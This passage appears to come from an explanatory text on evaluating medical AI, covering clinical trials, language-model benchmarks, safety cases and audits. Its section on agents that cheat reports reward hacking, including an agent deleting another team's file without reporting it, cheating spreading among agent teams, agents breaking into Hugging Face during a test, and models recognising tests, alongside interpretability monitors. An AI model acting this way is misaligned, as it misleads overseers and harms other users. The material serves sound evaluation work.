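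AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* therefore overstates the result, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The trial does support using the software to reduce radiologists' workload. Their reading fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and specificity stayed at 98.5%.

Sensitivity was also significantly higher with the software, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the software group, but that only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have caused symptoms much later or never. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes this possibility less worrying but does not rule it out.

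### A faster report and no faster diagnosis

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of queue the Manchester hospitals were preparing, but with another company's software. Their trial, LungIMPACT, covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts, all requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the software moved abnormal X-rays up the queue. Radiologists could see its findings every day, so the trial measured only the effect of reordering.

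| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. With 558 cancers in the trial, the confidence interval for time to diagnosis still allows an improvement of up to 17%, or about a week. But the researchers found that slow follow-up was a good explanation for the lack of effect. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 patients in the whole trial had one that soon. Woznitza says in UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything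 that happens next". The Manchester silent run could estimate how many X-rays would move up the queue, but it could not show whether moving them would help patients.

The software might do more good as a check on radiologists' reports. In 53 of the patients with cancer, it had flagged an abnormality that the report did not mention, and these patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Following up every disagreement would take a lot of expert time, though. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the software and the report differed, and found nothing that needed action in 21,511.

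### A stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested a stethoscope with software that detects heart failure and two other heart conditions. The trial randomised 205 British family practices, 96 of which received the device. After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in those practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (interval 0.86 to 1.02).

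Doctors used the device for 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so they examined fewer than 2% of those patients with it. Even an excellent device could not make much difference to the overall rate when used on so few patients. One of the researchers explains in Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that some practices used it less over time because it added steps and fitted badly with their record systems.

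The same page emphasises that patients examined with the device had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as patients who were not. That comparison isn't randomised. Doctors listen to the hearts of people they are worried about, so these patients would have had more diagnoses with an ordinary stethoscope too. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, relies on the randomised comparison instead and finds no good evidence of a benefit.

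Software seems to do better when it is built into clinical work than when it only sends alerts. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, found a clear difference between the two. One study of a built-in system, covering 6,848 American patients with pneumonia, reported 38% lower odds of death within 30 days.

### Models that change before the trial ends

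A common objection to randomised trials is that developers will have replaced the model by the time the results appear. MASAI enrolled its first patient in 2021, and its final results appeared in 2026. LungIMPACT's researchers kept the software unchanged for the 17 months of the trial.

The problem is worst for language models. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Enrolment took only three months in 2025, but the results came out in June 2026. Another trial from that month, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic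 Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, already used ChatGPT-5.1. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such systems can do.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

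A trial's findings about staff and workflow can remain useful after the model is out of date. The officers often disregarded good advice, the opposite of automation bias, so a newer model might not have changed the result much. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought that 72% of their decisions about the advice were unjustified. Woznitza and colleagues likewise expect their result to apply to other chest X-ray software. The product they tested had found something abnormal in about 90% of the patients with cancer, so they think a modest difference in accuracy would be unlikely to change the result.

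One reply to the objection is an adaptive trial, in which researchers examine the results at planned points and change the trial by rules they wrote beforehand. They might stop early, drop a version of the system that is doing badly or add a new one. Each extra look at the results raises the risk of a false success due to chance. With five evenly spaced looks at the usual 5% significance level, the risk rises to about 14%, so the rules must require stronger evidence than usual at each look. Researchers must also analyse the patients treated with each version separately, which leaves fewer patients in each analysis.

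Another reply is staged release, in which a hospital starts with a silent trial, as in Manchester, then uses the model on some days or in some departments, and expands only if the results hold up. If the hospital randomly chooses which days or departments come first, each stage is also a small randomised trial. LungIMPACT showed that this can be practical, since it used routine records and did not need each patient's consent. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. A hospital could detect a change in reporting time within weeks, but LungIMPACT took 17 months to collect 558 cancer cases, and the faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses.

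## Tests of language models and agents

A supplier may replace a language model before a trial of it finishes, so most evidence about these systems comes from quicker tests. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that works over many steps using tools, which let it run code, search files or request a patient's blood results.

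### Why the earlier methods strain

Unlike the pneumonia model, which takes an X-ray and returns a number, a chatbot accepts any text, and patients can describe the same chest pain in many ways. Before drawing a representative sample of these inputs, testers have to decide which users and questions it should represent.

A chatbot's answers also vary between runs, because the model usually picks each word at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Suppose one model always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Both average 80%, so a tester who asks each question once cannot tell them apart. But if five patients ask the same question, the first model gives all five the right answer for 80% of questions, and the second does so for only 33% (0.8⁵).

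Suppliers also keep changing their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes an October update to two models, and by mid-November the company had released GPT-6.2 Sol. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher overall than its predecessor but 14 points lower on one part of a coding test, where it more often left out key facts. A hospital that had tested only the older version would not know whether the new one omits facts from its patient summaries.

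One model also serves thousands of uses. The same chatbot can draft emails and read users' medical records if they connect them, an option OpenAI began offering Americans in 2026 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*). Explaining a blood result to a patient and summarising a chart for a surgeon are different intended uses in which different errors cause harm, but a single score for "medicine" averages across them.

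### How testers build medical benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The oldest medical benchmarks for language models consist of multiple-choice questions from licensing exams or medical journals. They are easy to score because a program only has to compare the chosen option with the answer key. But clinicians treating real patients don't get a list of options that includes the right answer.

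HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, scores free text instead. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply. For each conversation, doctors wrote a list of criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points. A second language model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is:

*score = points earned / sum of all positive points*

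Suppose a user's father has crushing chest pain. A reply might earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about his medicines, and lose 8 for suggesting that he wait and see. A reply that advises calling an ambulance but adds that the pain may well pass would score 10 − 8 = 2 of a possible 15 points, or 13%. Grading replies this way is closer to real use than an exam is, but the score depends on which criteria the doctors wrote and how the model applies them. A long reply can also earn points for details that a frightened user would never read.

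Other benchmarks simulate a medical consultation. A second language model plays the patient, using a case description hidden from the model under test, which has to ask the right questions before it makes a diagnosis. In a version for agents, the cases come from hospital records, and the agent decides which examinations, laboratory results and scans to look at.

OpenAI's tests of its October update included HealthBench and newer benchmarks of mental health conversations, some with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that the model behind the free version of ChatGPT had caught up by June with the company's best models on health tests that OpenAI wrote itself.

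### Removing the pictures

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft examined whether high scores on medical exam questions reflect medical skill. They used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* that pair a short case description with images such as scans or photographs of skin. They removed the images, shuffled the answer options, or replaced an image with one that made a different option correct. The table shows the accuracy of three of the six models they tested.

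| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 743 NEJM questions | 80.9% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, without images | 67.6% | 65.0% | 37.3% |
| 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 46.3% |
| The same, options reordered | 70.9% | 70.3% | 46.9% |
| The same, without images | 37.7% | 37.1% | 3.4% |
| The same, without images, options reordered | 32.0% | 33.1% | 0.6% |
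| 40 NEJM questions tied to a visual feature | 83.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| The same, with a swapped image | 51.7% | 47.5% | 41.7% |

A model may legitimately score well without images, since a good case description can be enough for a diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy on the *JAMA* questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without them, and clinicians who reviewed the benchmark agreed that the text alone is enough for most of it. The 175 questions are a better test because clinicians picked them for having text that gave no useful clue. Without the image, a model should have scored about 20% by guessing among five options, but GPT-5 scored 37.7%.

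When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The clues must therefore have been in the original set of options, perhaps because the model had seen the published questions during training, which would be a form of leakage. With the images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, because the wrong options had become easy to rule out.

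The evidence about reordering is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that models change their answers "under trivial prompt changes". Reordering lowered the scores of three models by 4 to 6 percentage points (ten questions for GPT-5), but only when the images were missing. With the images, the same three models scored slightly higher after reordering, and only the smaller o4-mini scored lower, by about 3 points. Reordering may still have changed individual answers from right to wrong and from wrong to right, since these changes would offset each other in the average.

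Swapping the images produced the largest drops, of 24 to 34 points in four of the five models tested. Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on associations between pictures and answers learned in training. But a model that ignored the new picture would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 was right on about half of these questions, so the picture influenced its answers. The researchers also acknowledge that some new images may have been harder to read.

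GPT-4o's score of 3.4% without images was the lowest in the table because the model usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response for a doctor when a scan is missing, but the benchmark counted refusals as errors, so models that guessed scored higher.

### Untidy case histories

Exam questions are also tidier than patients' accounts of their illnesses. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 new cases written by clinicians, each in a clean version and an altered one. There were 40 cases for each of six alterations: irrelevant detail, everyday wording, a patient who contradicts the test results, emotional language, events out of order, and a change in the patient's sex, age or place of residence.

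The models performed similarly on the clean versions, with five of the seven correctly judging the urgency of 39 cases out of 40. They differed more on the altered versions, most clearly when a patient's account contradicted the evidence, as when someone with signs of alcoholic liver disease denied drinking. Of the cases each model had first judged correctly, GPT-5 changed to a wrong answer in nine (27%) and DeepSeek, whose weights are public, in two (6%). Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to the patient, but they did not test this explanation.

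They also scored how well each model picked out the relevant facts. Emotional language lowered GPT-5's score by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. The score is the share of relevant facts that a reply includes, multiplied by the share of its facts that are relevant, and divided by the logarithm of the reply's length. The published formula cannot produce a value above 3.3, but many of the reported scores are higher. The researchers presumably multiplied by some constant, so the scores are useful only for comparing models.

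Stability alone is a poor criterion for passing a model. One model with compressed weights, which takes less memory to run, changed its answer in only 5% of the contradiction cases, but it was also much worse than the largest models at extracting facts from a cluttered history. A model that uses little of the history is unlikely to change its answer because of it, so testers need to report flip rates alongside accuracy.

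The study's most surprising claim, that further training on medical text makes a model less safe, is based on two small models, Qwen3-8B and a version of it fine-tuned for medicine.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned when the patient contradicted the evidence | 9 of 33 | 14 of 28 |
| Right judgments of urgency abandoned after everyday wording | 21% | 29% |
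| Pairs of cases in which the patient's sex, age or residence changed the judgment | 6 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

Shen and colleagues' significance tests compare the fine-tuned model with itself before the alteration, or with much larger models. In a simple comparison with the original model, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the top row about 7% of the time, and the figure for the bottom row is about the same. The fine-tuned model also did slightly better than the original at extracting facts from emotional accounts, though both did very badly. The result gives hospitals good reason to test a medical version against the general model it came from, but it does not show that fine-tuning usually does harm.

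All the cases came from clinicians at one institution, and a language model scored the replies, although it agreed well with clinicians on a sample. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this study or *The Illusion of Readiness* on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. The percentages from both studies are therefore out-of-date estimates of how often leading models err, but a hospital could still use the same alterations to test any model it plans to use.

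### A model alone and a person with a model

In all these tests, the model receives a complete case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an ordinary person supplies the information. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

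Participants read scenarios that doctors had written, such as a young man's sudden severe headache after a night out. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models | Compared with the control group |
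|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | No better |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No better |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's opening message left out information the model needed. Models also mentioned relevant conditions that people then omitted from their final answers. Two people who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words received opposite advice.

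The models in this study are now old, and newer ones might ask better questions. But the 60-percentage-point gap in naming conditions arose in conversations with users, so a higher exam score would not necessarily close it. Bean and colleagues also tested the models with simulated patients, but these tests did not predict the failures they had seen with real users. Simulated patients tend to describe their symptoms clearly and follow good advice. Tests with members of the public are therefore hard to replace for a chatbot that the public will use.

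### Guessing and stated confidence

A person who relies on a chatbot needs it to admit when it does not know. Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on a broad range of subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, where the alternative was to decline:

*hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)*

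In November 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its late-October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models therefore differ widely in how they handle questions they cannot answer.

The rate does not measure how often a model's answers are wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose one model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest, making 177 errors. Another gets 300 right and guesses on 11% of the rest, making 77 errors. About 20% of each model's answers are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on this test, so its answers are wrong less often than 59% suggests. The questions also range well beyond medicine, so a hospital would have to measure both accuracy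 and this rate on the kind of questions it expects the model to answer.

A model can also state a probability for its answer, and testers can check its calibration as they would for any other model. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, calculated the probability from outside instead. Their agent diagnosed patients from hospital records step by step, looking at the history, the examination, the laboratory results and the scans. At each step, another language model estimated the probability *s* that the step fitted a published clinical guideline for the agent's final diagnosis. In its simplest form, the method adds up the log-odds of these ratings:

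*S = Σ ln( s / (1 − s) )*

Ratings of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 have log-odds of 2.20, −0.41 and 1.39, which add up to 3.18. The 0.4 lowers the total. A rating like this might occur when a patient lacks a fever that the guideline leads doctors to expect. A logistic regression fitted to cases with known answers then converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

The full method had an AUROC above 0.94 for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. When the agent made several attempts at each case and the method picked the most probable diagnosis, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. Without the guidelines, the ratings did not reliably separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The evidence covers only three diseases in one American database, and the last step needs labelled cases, so the probabilities may be wrong at a hospital with different patients or records.

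### Agents that cheat

Unlike the pneumonia model, agents can interfere with the test. In reward hacking, an agent satisfies an automated check without doing the task properly, for example by editing the scoring program, so a high score provides no evidence of ability.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward hacking test runs each agent through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. For the Claude and Grok models, the table includes figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються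 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean less. If the test consisted of 125 runs, 0.8% would be a single case of cheating, and the true rate could be as high as 3.8% at 95% confidence. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the scenarios are.

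A low rate on one test does not guarantee honest work elsewhere. Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but pleasing a grader is harder to detect than deleting a file. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it had checked for cheating in tests of hacking skill had cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% to 14.1% for four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic, over 475 runs each. AISI counted any action outside the task's rules, so its rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's. When asked afterwards, the agents described what they had done as wrong less than half the time,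 so asking them was little help.

Agents that work in teams can cheat much more than the same agents do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated as well. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to use a team of agents therefore needs to test them as a team, because testing them individually may greatly underestimate how often they will cheat.

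During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Testers of capable agents therefore have to secure the test environment as well as design the tasks.

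### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and adding more test cases of the same kind would not correct for this. The model does not necessarily perform better when it recognises a test. Forkast, a news site, describes an assessment in which a model tried to game the test but, in about 70% of the samples, was completely wrong about what the test measured. It helps to make tests look more like real work, or to run the model silently on live cases, where there is no test to recognise.

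Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity by recording the outputs of an inner layer while the model works. They can train a small classifier on recordings from honest and dishonest runs, then use it to flag new runs that resemble the dishonest ones. They can also translate the activity into text, which might reveal that the model has identified a task as a test even if its output doesn't mention it. This could show whether an agent behaves well in general or only because it has noticed the test, which may not be clear from its answers alone.

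These tools need testing too, because a classifier trained on known kinds of cheating may miss a new kind, just as a pneumonia model may fail on a new scanner. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey of Anthropic writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving more practical. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors on its deployed systems on such tools, but its researchers do not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from one of these tools is a good reason to investigate an agent, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the agent worked honestly.

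## Safety cases and independent audits

A safety case combines the evidence about a system into one written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a pneumonia model that a hospital is ready to use, this evidence may include a held-out test, an external study, a stress test and a silent trial, each measuring something different in different patients. Auditors check the system and its records.

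### A short safety case

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough to support each claim. Authors can easily leave out the arguments, because a good test result may seem sufficient on its own.

Suppose a hospital wants to use the model to move adult emergency patients with probable pneumonia up the radiologist's queue. Each flagged patient moves ahead of others, so patients whose pneumonia the model misses will wait longer, as will patients with other urgent conditions. The hospital's top claim, that reordering the queue is acceptably safe, rests on three smaller claims.

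| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 80% of pneumonia patients at the hospital that developed it | It flagged 90 of 100 in a held-out test | The 95% interval, 83% to 94%, is above 80% | Supported |
| It does the same at the hospital that will use it | The same test | The two hospitals have similar patients and scanners | Not supported, because nobody has compared them |
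| Patients it does not flag still get a report within four hours | Queue times worked out from a silent trial | The longest wait was under four hours | Supported |

The held-out test is sound, but it used data from another hospital. A large enough local test could provide the missing evidence. Flagging 63 of 70 local pneumonia patients would be just sufficient, but flagging 35 of 39 would not, even though both rates are about 90%, because the sample is smaller.

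### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes how to build a safety case while developing a model. The team writes part of the safety argument at the end of each of six stages, and may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem late.

During scoping, engineers work out how the whole system could cause harm and how much of that risk the model has to control. If a radiologist also checks every X-ray, the model may need to control less of it, though the engineers must allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In the requirements stage, they turn the model's share of risk control into targets that testers can measure, such as 80% sensitivity even when an image is rotated by up to 15 degrees.

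Data management covers whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is rarely achievable. AMLAS gives the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A team that cannot cover them all has to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable.

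During model learning, developers record their decisions and test candidate models. Verification then requires people sufficiently independent of the developers, and data the developers have never seen. The people who collect this data look for realistic cases that might make the model fail. During deployment, engineers connect the model to the real equipment and monitor whether earlier assumptions still hold. For example, if testers used images from only two makes of scanner, the software could reject images from a third.

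AMLAS requires considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports that it produced 34 pieces of evidence. Even so, the safety case covers only the learned component. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements for the wider system are correct, and engineers must justify them in a separate safety case.

### AMLAS applied to sepsis treatment

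*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The model learned from hospital records which sequences of doses tended to precede survival. Clinical experts defined four hazardous decisions, and the researchers counted how often doctors in the records had made them.

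| Hazardous decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose despite signs of excess fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

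The doctors made hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original model recommended hazardous decisions at 20,079, about 7% fewer. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for each hazardous decision, the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

These results support a much narrower claim than "the model is safe". The researchers counted decisions in the same records they had used for training, and the penalty targeted exactly the decisions they later counted. The retrained model still recommended nearly 19,000 of those decisions, although a fixed rule in the software could have blocked them all.

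Some of the decisions may also have been right, since doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage and may tolerate low pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well. A rate of 54% could mean that doctors often make a dangerous mistake or that the experts' definition includes many reasonable decisions, and it is impossible to tell which from the records. Festor and colleagues did not carry out AMLAS's data management or field testing, and they describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands.

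### Arguing towards a conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that their authors start from the conclusion. The definition AMLAS adopts requires a "compelling" case that a system is safe, which encourages authors to look for support rather than refutation. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made this criticism at length.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the key dangers. They had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for so long.

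One remedy is to make authors write down their doubts. AMLAS requires this at each stage, and Festor and colleagues list caveats beside each hazard, such as the lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure. Writing down a doubt doesn't resolve it, but it shows reviewers what to question. Another is to have someone outside the team try to prove the case wrong. AMLAS applies this idea to testing and recommends more independence where a failure would be more serious.

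Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the hospital's three claims, and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only 73% (0.9³) confident that all three are true. Such numbers are judgments and can look more precise than they are, but they help because a reader of three persuasive arguments can easily overlook how the doubts add up.

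There is little direct evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Britain has required them for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster, but other rules and equipment changed too, so a fall in accidents would not show that safety cases caused it. The sepsis study measured a model's recommendations but did not test whether preparing a safety case protected patients.

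### Who audits, and what they can see

In an internal audit, an organisation's staff examine a system their colleagues built. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's product, as when a hospital checks a model before buying it. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both examines the system. Internal auditors usually have the most access to information but depend on the company for their jobs, while outsiders are freer to criticise but may have little access.

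| Access | What an auditor can check | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the tests match the intended use | All auditors, though outsiders may see only a selection |
| Outputs on cases the auditor chooses ("black box") | Errors in particular groups, and the effect of altered inputs | Internal auditors, and others if the developer provides a way |
| The model itself ("white box") | Its inner layers, and inputs designed to exploit its weights | Internal auditors, rarely others |
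| Training and test data | Leakage and wrong labels | Internal auditors, rarely others |

In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) argue that black-box access provides most of the benefit of having the model itself. They treat access to the full training data as a low priority because the model's errors on that data reveal little about its errors in use. But auditors may need the data to find leakage, as Kapoor and Narayanan did for the civil war studies.

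### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues set out five steps and illustrate them with a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues report that model's full results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022). On 400 X-rays from the Australian hospital where they developed it, the model's AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists.

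Scoping defines the intended use and effect on care. The hip model was meant to find fractures in emergency patients so that they would reach surgery sooner. In mapping, the auditors trace a patient's path through the hospital and list what could go wrong. They score each risk for severity and frequency, and sometimes for how easily staff would notice the failure. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The combined score only ranks the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating any value as a safe limit.

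Next the auditors collect the material they need, including earlier test results, a description of the data and, if possible, a way to run the model on new cases. They start testing by examining every known error. The hip model had made ten errors, and a radiologist noticed that many of them involved misshapen bones. No label for such bones existed, so the researchers searched all 400 X-rays and found six that showed them. The model had misjudged three of these six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

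With three errors in a group of six, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 19% to 81%, and choosing a group because it contains errors exaggerates its error rate. The researchers reasonably present the finding as a possible weakness to investigate. They also found that the model had missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would be unlikely to overlook.

Auditors should also compare groups they expect to differ. Liu and colleagues cite a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had an AUROC of 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. In the last part of testing, auditors alter the inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays.

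In an external test at Stanford, the hip model had an AUROC of 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Australia, its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say this would make the model clinically unusable there. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to about 97%, with a specificity of 88%. But they chose the new threshold using the same 81 X-rays they tested it on, so another test would have to confirm it.

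In the final step, reflection, the auditors decide what to do about the errors. Developers can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can add human checks, exclude some patients or stop using it. For the hip model, the auditors recommended watching for errors in patients with deformed bones and excluding those patients if the problem was confirmed.

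The five steps come from a method that Raji and colleagues published in 2020 for internal auditors at any kind of company. The method makes auditing part of development. Every stage produces documents, and the process ends with a decision about whether to release the product. Auditors interview the people involved, assess the social impact and judge the product against the company's own principles. Liu and colleagues narrowed the focus to clinical harm and added the hospital's tasks.

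Oakden-Rayner helped to develop the hip model, carried out its audit and co-wrote the audit method, so the audit was not independent. It still found faults that the main results did not show, which suggests that a structured search is useful even when a developer does it. A buyer would have more reason to trust a favourable result from an outside auditor.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Its Local Law 144 covers software that helps choose people for jobs or promotion. Employers who use it must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results (*Auditing Work*, 2024).

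The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

*impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group*

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 120 of 400 men (30%) and 66 of 300 women (22%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73. American employment specialists often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law requires no action at any value. Ratios are also erratic for small groups. If the tool recommends two applicants from a group of ten, the group's ratio is 0.67, and one more recommendation would raise it to 1.

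The ratio is not evidence that the tool works, because software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, or whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

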